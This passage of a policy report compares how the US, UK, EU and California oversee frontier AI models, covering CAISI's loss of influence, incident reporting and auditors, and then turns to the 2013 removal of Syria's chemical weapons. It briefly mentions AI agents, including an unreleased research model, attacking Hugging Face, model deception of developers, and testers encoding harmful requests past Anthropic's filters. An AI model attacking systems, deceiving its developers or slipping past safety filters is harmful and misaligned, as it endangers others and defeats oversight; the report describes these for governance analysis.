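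The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short. Joe O'Brien adds that it could also miss models that a company never intends to release. The order allows a company to ask about a model under development, but the timing of the government's access depends on the date the model is released to partners, and a model that stays inside the company has no such date. This omission is serious because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July was an unreleased research model.

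The order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its plans for 2027. The agencies had 30 days to set up the clearinghouse and 60 days, until 1 August, to produce the benchmark and the scheme. These deadlines were tight for work that needs rare specialists, especially since the order also included an instruction to start hiring more of them.

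### How CAISI lost ground

The Commerce Department was already doing much of this work when Trump signed the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in August 2024 to let the department test their models, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to match the administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* says those priorities come from the Secretary of Commerce and the AI Action Plan.

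CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That figure comes from NIST, as reported in Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Companies often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, which let testers measure what a model can do, including tasks its safeguards would normally block. The new tests would take place in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

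CAISI was already having trouble keeping a director. In April Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, left the post after four days. A Commerce Department official told The Daily Signal that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department chose someone else. But according to a Washington Post account repeated in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. A Commerce spokesperson quoted in Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) said that NIST director Arvind Raman would also serve as CAISI's acting director.

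The halt to publication came in June. A Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public assessments while agencies carried out the executive order. They also said the White House had made CAISI take down its announcement of the May agreements. Some officials were reportedly annoyed that the order created a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. The White House did not address those claims directly. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and "working closely together".

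A temporary halt would have been reasonable, since a public report could reveal what a classified benchmark measures. But the order's deadlines passed in August, when members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and CAISI was still not publishing its research in November. It made at least one exception, for its joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July.

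CAISI also had little influence over the government's hardest decisions about models. In early summer the Commerce Department imposed export controls that blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision on Anthropic to a struggle among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, and former AI adviser David Sacks. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the block, but its results apparently made little difference. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

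Transformer's account relies partly on other outlets' reporting and on unnamed sources. If it is right, it is evidence against the idea that putting two functions in one department makes them work together. The Commerce Department had both the evaluator and the legal power to block a model, much as the Pentagon in 2003 had both the soldiers and the people meant to rebuild Iraq. The episode also changes what "voluntary" means in the June order, because a company that remembers the export controls may think it unwise to refuse a test.

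As another measure of CAISI's influence, Transformer points to the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, which list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The difference may reflect the quality of CAISI's work, but its findings may also have been classified, or officials may have preferred to keep them private.

As of November, CAISI has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, two unnamed former government officials who said they knew of the discussions said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and referred in a statement to the president's new task force on AI.

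Critics fear that political staff could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre attention and money. Both are possible, but the informality is a problem in either case. Congress would know whom to question if officials formally moved the centre into the White House. But if staff show a draft to somebody there and then change it, investigators may later have the same difficulty Hughes had with the missing decision in the Salisbury inquiry.

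### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October, five days after he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on safety. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general. According to his announcement, reproduced in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), the force will coordinate the federal effort to keep the United States ahead in AI and will protect Americans' interests. It reports to the president and to Wiles.

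Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the War Department, and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth as members, and Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Bessent.

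The force is a coordinator, and nobody has announced that it will test models itself. It held its first meeting in mid-October, adopted a charter, and asked the president's outside science advisers to study three kinds of risk. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) lists these as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. They go well beyond hacking, so the study could lead to new assignments for the hazards that the June orders left without a named tester.

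The force has 120 days to report to Trump. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement, or about ten days later if it began with the first meeting. According to Hindustan Times, it will cover cybersecurity, civil liberties, the risks of AI, standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation could do. Under its reported charter, the force will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Such a law would have applied to the compromised server that OpenAI found on 5 July.

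Coordinators with a stake in the outcome may find it hard to be fair. Clayton leads the intelligence agencies, which help write the test methods and want to use the best models quickly. Ferguson's agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, while the force he helps to lead has to keep the American industry ahead, so he faces the conflict between promotion and safety himself. But a coordinating body without agency heads could be easy to ignore, whereas Clayton and his colleagues can at least give orders to their own staffs.

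It is also uncertain how much the force will do to make companies keep the September accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, keep an internal team that checks those controls, and bring in an independent outside reviewer. Clayton told CNBC in October that the force had set out a protocol for making sure the companies keep these promises. Three weeks later, ABC News reported that the administration had still not said how it would monitor the companies. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, objects that the force lacks a lasting strategy backed by Congress. Her point is hard to dispute, because the next president could dissolve the force on the first day in office.

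### Security agencies or civilians

The main argument for having security agencies test AI models is their knowledge of cyberattacks. The NSA presumably knows which software flaws foreign spies are exploiting and what the best human hackers can do. A tester without that information might dismiss an attack that would work against a system only the government knows is vulnerable. Keeping the test questions secret also prevents companies from training their models on them.

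But testers outside the NSA can be given classified knowledge. CAISI planned to test models in classified environments, and Biden's memorandum assigned tests of hacking ability to two evaluators, one for classified testing and one for unclassified testing. The NSA also has its own use for models that hack well, because it breaks into foreign networks, and NSPM-11 instructs national security agencies to get advanced models to their staff without delay. This could make the NSA lenient towards a supplier, or too willing to keep a useful model out of other people's hands. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but such evidence may never emerge if the benchmark is secret.

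Civilian testers can publish their findings. Before June, other researchers could read CAISI's, compare them with their own and point out mistakes. Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies had more control. Companies have also worked with CAISI's staff since 2024. In June, OpenAI asked the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised the sophistication of CAISI's tests. OpenAI's view is useful because CAISI has tested its models, but a company may also like an evaluator that cannot stop a release.

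Sacks worries instead that an overzealous process could slow new models, no matter who runs it. This is less of a risk under the June scheme than it would be under a licensing requirement. The order gives neither the NSA nor CAISI a veto, so a false alarm from either would cause some delay and embarrassment but need not keep a harmless model off the market. A second test therefore has fairly small drawbacks, and the government could have both teams test the same model separately, with CAISI publishing whatever is safe to release.

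### Who should set the standard

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads the order as having the NSA director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. She objects that no outside technical expert is in a position to catch a mistake.

Liu proposes that the War Department appoint independent assessors from the research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. These centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and contracts with the agencies involved. They do not depend on AI companies for money, so they have no stake in how a model scores. The agencies would still make the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the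 order does not define what makes a hospital or a bank eligible for early access.

It can be reasonable for one agency to both set a standard and apply it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes its own rules and licenses reactors under them, but it publishes those rules, so a company or a critic can argue that the commission misapplied one. The NSA keeps its threshold secret, which makes an outside check more valuable.

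The proposed assessors would be better protected from the companies than from the government. The War Department sponsors the centres that Liu names, and the NSA is part of that department. If the centres used the NSA's benchmark, they would also miss whatever it misses. The assessors would be more useful if they could design some of their own tests. Adding a step to the process would also take time, and the government has at most 30 days with a model. Liu thinks the cost is manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist. That seems right, but it is less certain that there would be enough time.

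Bearman reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He doubts that government testers can keep up with the number of new models, and suggests rules to give qualified outside evaluators access. Outside evaluators would also remain if any one executive order ended, which is a strong argument given CAISI's history.

### Where to put CAISI

CAISI's position in the Commerce Department is also awkward, because the department exists to promote economic growth and its officials hear from companies that want to sell their models. Two unnamed sources told Transformer that some members of Congress have therefore discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State Department.

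The nuclear and offshore oil regulators show that such a conflict can do harm, but the comparison is imperfect because they could refuse permits, a power CAISI lacks. A Commerce Secretary who wanted a model released would not need to influence CAISI's verdict, since he could ignore it. The conflict would become more serious if Congress gave CAISI power over releases.

The alternatives have conflicts of their own. The Energy Department has experience with nuclear secrets and very large computers, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the War Department buys AI. The State Department's diplomatic experience would help with joint tests abroad, but the department has little reason to employ people who can examine a model in detail. Moving an agency also takes up its staff's time, as the offshore bureaus found, and CAISI has few staff to spare.

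CAISI's funding may matter more than where it is housed. Congress allocates it $10 million a year, which ABC News puts at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, because CAISI is also spending half of a two-year loan of $10 million. By either count, the British government spends far more on UK AISI, roughly $80 million to $90 million, although most of the leading companies are American.

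Two proposals in Congress would change this:

- The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The House Science Committee considered it in the last week of June. Some members wanted more money, but a rule against exceeding the appropriators' ceiling stopped their amendments. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST, either for another office in the Commerce Department or as a separate agency within it, and whether it needs more powers.
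- The Great American AI Act, a draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would license private organisations to audit AI companies. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its advice. The draft would also override some state laws, too broadly for most Democrats, and by July it had almost no chance of passing as a whole in the current Congress. Its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately.

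Neither would require a company to submit a model to the government before release. The Congressional Research Service mentions a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment. The Service leaves it to Congress to decide whether voluntary testing is enough.

Writing CAISI's role into law would make it harder to abolish and might help it recruit, since few specialists will leave a well-paid job for an office that could be closed within a year. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects the smaller bill would let CAISI do much the same work a little better. Even with the bill, a president could still remove a director after four days and officials could still tell the staff to stop publishing, as happened in 2026. To prevent this, Congress would also have to give the director a fixed term and require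 CAISI to release an unclassified summary of each evaluation by a set date.

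## How the United Kingdom, the European Union and California divide AI oversight

Even if Congress gave CAISI's director a fixed term, the company that built a dangerous model could still decide whether to release it. The United Kingdom is in roughly that position, because its evaluator is larger than CAISI but has no more legal power. The European Union has given the European Commission, its executive, authority over the models themselves. California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report their worst incidents, and its attorney general can sue those that don't.

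| | United Kingdom | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | UK AISI, if the company agrees | The companies; the Commission's AI Office can also run its own tests | The companies |
| Who makes the rules | Parliament, and regulators applying existing laws | EU legislators, with guidelines from the Commission | The state legislature; each company writes its own safety plan |
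| Who enforces them | Sector regulators | The AI Office for general-purpose models, national authorities for most products | The attorney general |
| Who receives incident reports | Different regulators, depending on the harm | The AI Office for the riskiest models, national authorities for products | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Who promotes the industry | The Cabinet Office and the business department | The Commission, including the AI Office | Several state agencies |
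| Who decides in a dispute | Ministers | The Commission, subject to the EU's courts | State courts |

### Britain's evaluator

UK AISI's findings have changed what companies do. In September 2025 Anthropic described how testers from UK AISI and CAISI had encoded harmful requests in a way that its filters did not detect. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking only that method. The testers needed no legal powers because Anthropic wanted to find the weakness. If it had disagreed with them about the danger, they could have tried to persuade it but could not have forced it to act.

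The British government also has to keep negotiating for access. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, says that officials spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government to retain UK AISI's access to the most powerful models before release. They succeeded, and UK AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon by October. But an American administration that wanted to keep a model's abilities secret might be less helpful next time. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company and the government disagree about safety.

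The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran UK AISI until July 2026, says the institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. Its budget was £66 million in 2025/26. DSIT planned to give it £60 million in each of the next four years, a cut of about 9% before inflation, while the models it tests were improving quickly. The Budget of late 2026 put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives no figure for UK AISI's share.

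Some of UK AISI's influence comes from personal connections. According to Transformer, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in 2025. These connections probably help a warning reach someone who can act on it, but they could disappear when the two officials change jobs.

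### Regulators for each sector

Most of the legal powers belong to regulators that existed before modern AI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, Ofcom regulates online platforms, and the medicines regulator oversees medical devices. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 regulators have responsibilities relating to AI. The NCSC, part of GCHQ, helps organisations under cyberattack but does not regulate them.

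The advantage of this arrangement is that each regulator knows its own field. A medicines regulator can tell whether an error in a dosing program would harm a patient. But most of the laws apply when someone uses an AI system, so they fall mainly on the user. If a hospital buys a program that gives poor advice about one ethnic group, the hospital is responsible, even if the fault arose when a developer in California trained the model. The hospital cannot retrain the model and may not even be able to examine it.

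Four of the regulators, including the ICO and Ofcom, coordinate their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The forum can help them avoid contradicting each other, but it cannot give them a power that none of them has.

In July 2026, Andy Burnham, the new UK prime minister, abolished DSIT. The Cabinet Office took over UK AISI, AI strategy and the job of getting public services to use AI, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that AI regulation went to the business department. The officials who evaluate AI and those who write regulatory policy therefore now work in different departments, both of which also promote AI.

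The conflict between promoting AI and making it safe predates the reorganisation. In 2025, Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the £240 million for UK AISI was part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for expanding the use of AI. As with CAISI, the conflict would matter more if the evaluator gained the power to block a model.

### Two proposals for a British regulator

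In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one new regulator. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. It concluded that people would suffer harm from AI and be unable to get redress.

The committee wants the new body to be the central place for complaints. It would also test AI systems, approve high-risk uses in advance, take dangerous systems off the market and order remedies for individuals, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Developers of powerful models would also have to submit them to UK AISI. The proposals would fill a gap, because no British regulator can now test a model before release or stop its release. But the new body and UK AISI could both test the same model, so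 Parliament would have to specify whose result counted.

Opponents mostly defend the sector regulators' expertise. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), lawyers at Brabners, warn in *AI & Human Rights* that a central body could apply the same rules to very different industries without understanding them. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, wants existing regulators to apply common principles, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The ICO told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Regulators also told it that legal powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation.

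These are good reasons to keep the sector regulators, but weaker reasons to have nobody in charge of the models, because a better-funded medicines regulator would still have no power over a developer whose model it had never been allowed to test. The growth duties that Harper mentions would also create a conflict within each regulator between promoting growth and protecting safety.

The business committee proposed a different division in November. It would also create a regulator, but keep it separate from UK AISI. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises who would do what:

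- Ministers would decide how much risk the public should accept.
- UK AISI would give them technical evidence.
- The regulator would enforce the limits. It could require independent checks of a company's claims, pause dangerous training or tests, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service.

This seems the better design for frontier models. Companies could keep discussing half-finished tests with UK AISI's researchers, who would not decide penalties, and ministers would have to answer to Parliament for the level of risk. The power to pause training also covers models a company never releases, such as the research model involved in the Hugging Face attack. However, the bill would need a rule on what UK AISI may share with the regulator, like the one CISA and the FBI would need after an attack by a company's agents.

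The government has not accepted either plan. In September, Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee's chair that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The deadline for answering the human rights committee passed in November without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Burnham then announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by himself, which could at least settle disputes between departments.

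Ministers have moved faster on emergencies. The Cabinet Office is planning with the NCSC, UK AISI and the digital department how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. A cyber security bill in Parliament would require providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Narayan says the government is also considering how to identify and report near misses.

The bill did not originally cover the government's own services. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was not finished. He promised a review of whether the bill's rules should apply to government services. Until they do, water companies will have a stricter legal duty to report attacks than the department will.

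### Models in Brussels, products in national capitals

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides oversight by what a company sells. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other companies build products on it. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models throughout the EU, while each country's authorities supervise most of the products. One office can therefore deal with a model on sale in 27 countries, and a national regulator with a faulty device in a local hospital.

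The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their most advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can add others. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice written by outside experts in 2025 gives deadlines for the first report: 2 days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 after a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 after a death and 15 after other serious harm. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the act.

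The AI Office could not enforce these duties at first, although they applied to new models from August 2025. Its enforcement powers began a year later, on 2 August 2026. A panel of independent scientists can prompt it to use them:

1. The panel suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk category.
2. It sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" with the facts and its reasons.
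3. The Commission informs a board of national representatives. It can then demand documents from the developer.
4. If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
5. If the tests raise a serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal.

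A developer that disobeys risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may act without an alert from the panel, and it does not have to act after receiving one. The panel is therefore a second reviewer without a veto, and a false alarm from it leads at most to an unnecessary investigation.

Few other governments have combined testing with the power to act on the results. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Almost none of the evaluators it lists had that power, and only the EU had a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. The EU's AI Office, too, has a conflict between promoting AI and keeping it safe, because it also supports European AI research and companies.

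### A dangerous model inside a medical product

Suppose a French company sells software that reads patients' records and recommends doses of cancer drugs. The software runs on a general-purpose model from an American developer. It recommends a fatal dose to a doctor at a German hospital, who follows the recommendation.

The EU's rules for medical devices require the manufacturer to report the death to the German device authority within 10 days. The authority can have the software taken off the German market while it investigates, and it can warn other countries. If the French company gave the model bad instructions, the device authorities can deal with the whole problem.

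If the fault is in the model, the German authority may need information that only the American developer has. The AI Act lets the authority ask the AI Office for help, and the office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. The office can also check whether the developer gave the French company the technical information the act requires. But it can order changes only to reduce a systemic risk, and one dosing error may not qualify. The device could then stay off the market while doctors kept using the same model for advice through other companies' products.

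The result would be different if a nurse found that the software also explained how to make a nerve agent. That danger is unrelated to medicine, so the German device authority has no reason to employ anyone who could assess it. The AI Office would be the right institution to investigate, and it could order the model's withdrawal. But withdrawing the model overnight might disable software in hundreds of hospitals, so the office would first need the device authorities to identify which products depended on it.

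Responsibility is harder to assign if the French company has trained the model further on medical records, which can weaken the model's safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company generally becomes responsible for a modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A medical software company would almost never use that much, so the American developer could remain responsible for a model whose safeguards the French company had weakened, while the French company was responsible only for the device.

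In Britain, the medicines regulator could take the same device off the market, but no one could order the developer to withdraw the model.

### Delays to the European rules

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to postpone its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. Those older laws still apply in the meantime. The Commission had argued that companies needed technical standards that were not ready. That is a fair reason for delay, but for now the AI Office has powers over models while national authorities wait for many of their new powers over products.

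The Commission's 2025 proposal for the amending law also put the AI Office in sole charge of products whose maker had built the underlying model. One office could then investigate a chatbot and its model together. This would not help in the hospital example, where different companies made the model and the device.

Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that the AI Act has faltered because of repeated delays, and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. He thinks countries without such developers should concentrate on how people use AI. Part of his argument is that the US government is unlikely to welcome European orders to American companies. One reply is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and a company that has to make a model safe for Europe has little reason to train a less safe one for everyone else. This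 reply holds only if the Commission is willing to use its powers, because a company can meet a weakly enforced rule with extra paperwork for its European customers and leave the model unchanged.

Another gap in the act is that it mainly governs models that companies put on the European market. A research model that stays inside an American laboratory may never come under the AI Office's authority, even if it breaks into a European server.

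### California's incident reports

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. About every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, which gives California some information about models that European officials may not see.

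In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

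The emergency office offers practical advantages, since it has staff on duty at night and already works with the police, hospitals and counties. But the law does not give it a team to test models or the power to shut them down. Officials who receive an alarming report would have to persuade the company to act or find another agency that can force it to.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers stolen or altered model weights and loss of control of a model only if they cause death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. The developer could therefore argue that it need not report such an attack, unless the agents' behaviour met the test for deception.

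According to Schwab and colleagues, Gomez and others compared incident reporting under California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act and found gaps that have also been found elsewhere. There is no duty to report near misses, no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, and no way to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. If a model gave ten hospitals slightly wrong doses, for example, each might have a minor problem, and without a way to add up the incidents, nobody would see the pattern.

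Companies could telephone officials only about the worst cases and send a short monthly list of near misses. Analysts could then look for patterns without treating every near miss as an emergency. This would address the usual argument for a high reporting threshold, which is that a lower one would produce more reports than officials could handle.

California's law can also overlap with federal law and the laws of other states. The Trump administration and many technology companies object to making developers follow different rules in each state. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept reports made under a suitable federal scheme instead of the state's own. This is a sensible way to avoid duplicate reports, but it cannot help until such a scheme exists.

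### Private verifiers and auditors

SB 53 leaves open who checks whether a company's safety plan is adequate. An early draft required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the law. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its published promises, but must first find out about the breach, and companies can reduce their risk of being sued by promising less.

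Private auditors and verifiers would deal with different parts of this gap. An auditor checks whether the company did what it promised in its plan, for example by reading test records and interviewing staff. A verifier judges whether the company's practices meet an outside standard. A company that follows a weak plan could therefore pass an audit but should fail verification.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which the government would authorise several private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Also in 2025, California state senator Jerry McNerney proposed a similar exchange in SB 813, a bill under which the attorney general would choose the private bodies.

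Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly. He also doubts laws based on model size, because further training can make a smaller model much more capable, and today's threshold will soon cover ordinary products. He favors overseeing the whole company instead, including its internal models and working practices. This approach would suit agents that cause trouble before release. Private bodies could probably hire specialists faster than a state agency.

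Developers may choose the most lenient verifier. Ball includes safeguards against this, but a verifier that depends on fees from three or four developers will find it hard to fail one of them. The state could assign verifiers to companies or pay the verifiers from a common fund, but either would weaken the competition that Ball values.

Legal protection makes a lenient verifier more harmful. If the verifier certifies a careless company, people injured by a misused model could find it harder to sue, and the company would have less reason to fear a lawsuit. The attorney general's office would then need its own technical staff to inspect some of the verifiers' work, but the reason for using private verifiers was that the state had too few technical staff.

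## Removing Syria's chemical weapons

The EU's AI Office can test a model and also order a company to withdraw it. In 2013 no international body held both kinds of power over Syria's chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, could inspect and verify, while the United Nations could protect the inspectors and talk to both sides in the civil war. Neither had a mandate to destroy the weapons itself. With help from several governments, they still cleared the country of its declared stockpile, about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, within nine months. The work of finding out what Syria had not declared, and who had used chemical weapons, has continued for more than twelve years.

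### The agreement of September 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. American intelligence estimated that more than 1,000 people died. UN investigators confirmed a large chemical attack, but their mandate did not include identifying who launched it. President Bashar al-Assad's government blamed rebels. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia, Assad's ally, on 14 September on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons by mid-2014. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day.

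The legal basis had three layers:

1. The convention requires any state that joins after 2007 to destroy its chemical weapons as soon as possible. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, sets the order of destruction and the checks.
2. The Executive Council set the first deadlines on 27 September. OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) also gave inspectors an "immediate and unfettered right to inspect any and all sites". If the OPCW's Director-General reported a delay, the council would meet within 24 hours.
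3. A few hours later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2118, which obliged Syria to comply with the OPCW's decision. It also authorised other countries to transport and destroy the weapons. They needed this permission because the convention forbids its members to acquire chemical weapons or pass them to anyone.

### Two organisations and one coordinator

In the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 October 2013 from the Secretary-General addressed to the President* (2013), Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon proposed how the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons should share the work. The two organisations had never run a joint mission before. This one would have about 100 staff, an office in Damascus and a support base in Cyprus.

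| Job | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Inspect sites and verify destruction | OPCW |
| Security, logistics, medical care, and contacts with the government and opposition groups | United Nations |
| Coordinate the mission | Sigrid Kaag, the Special Coordinator |
| Destroy equipment and empty munitions, and take the chemicals to port | Syrian government |
| Supply the ships and the destruction plants abroad | Other governments and private contractors |
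| Decide how to respond if Syria cheated | UN Security Council |

Kaag reported to both Ban and Ahmet Üzümcü, the OPCW's Director-General. The UN and the OPCW each paid for their own staff and tasks, and the OPCW clearly led on technical questions, which reduced the risk that having two superiors would cause the kind of trouble State and Defense had in Baghdad. The two organisations had also agreed in 2011 how to coordinate security, so OPCW staff worked under the UN's security system and nobody had to negotiate in Damascus over who could keep an inspector off a dangerous road.

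An advance team of 19 people from the OPCW and 16 from the UN reached Damascus on 1 October, four days after the resolution. Two mortar shells had landed near their hotel a few hours earlier. By 6 October, Syrian workers were cutting up missile warheads and bombs with torches and angle grinders while inspectors watched. The OPCW could start within days because it had been training inspectors since 1997, whereas Garner's office in Iraq had to build a team from nothing.

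The most dangerous chemicals had to leave the country because Syria said it could not destroy them at home in time. But a Danish ship loaded with mustard agent might make Denmark a possessor of chemical weapons, with the legal duties that brings. OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) solved this by separating ownership from control. Syria would own the chemicals until they were destroyed, but would lose possession and control once they left its territory. The countries that carried or destroyed them would not count as possessors. The decision also called for a plan that gave "clear responsibility at each stage for all chemicals".

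It also allowed Üzümcü to give transporters and disposal companies specific information about the weapons if Syria agreed and the recipients needed the information and signed a confidentiality agreement. The police in Salisbury had no comparable rule for briefing health officials.

### Deadlines and tonnes

Syrian crews drove the chemicals to the port of Latakia, where Danish and Norwegian cargo ships collected them under a naval escort that included Russian and Chinese vessels. Commercial plants in several countries destroyed some of the cargo. The rest went to an Italian port and then onto the Cape Ray, an American ship equipped to neutralise chemical agents at sea. It treated about 600 tonnes, including all the mustard agent and the main ingredient for sarin. Plants in Finland and Germany disposed of the liquid waste.

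| Step | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy production and mixing equipment | 1 November 2013 | Met |
| Remove the most dangerous chemicals | 31 December 2013 | First shipment on 7 January 2014 |
| Remove almost all the other chemicals | 5 February 2014 | Last shipment on 23 June 2014 |
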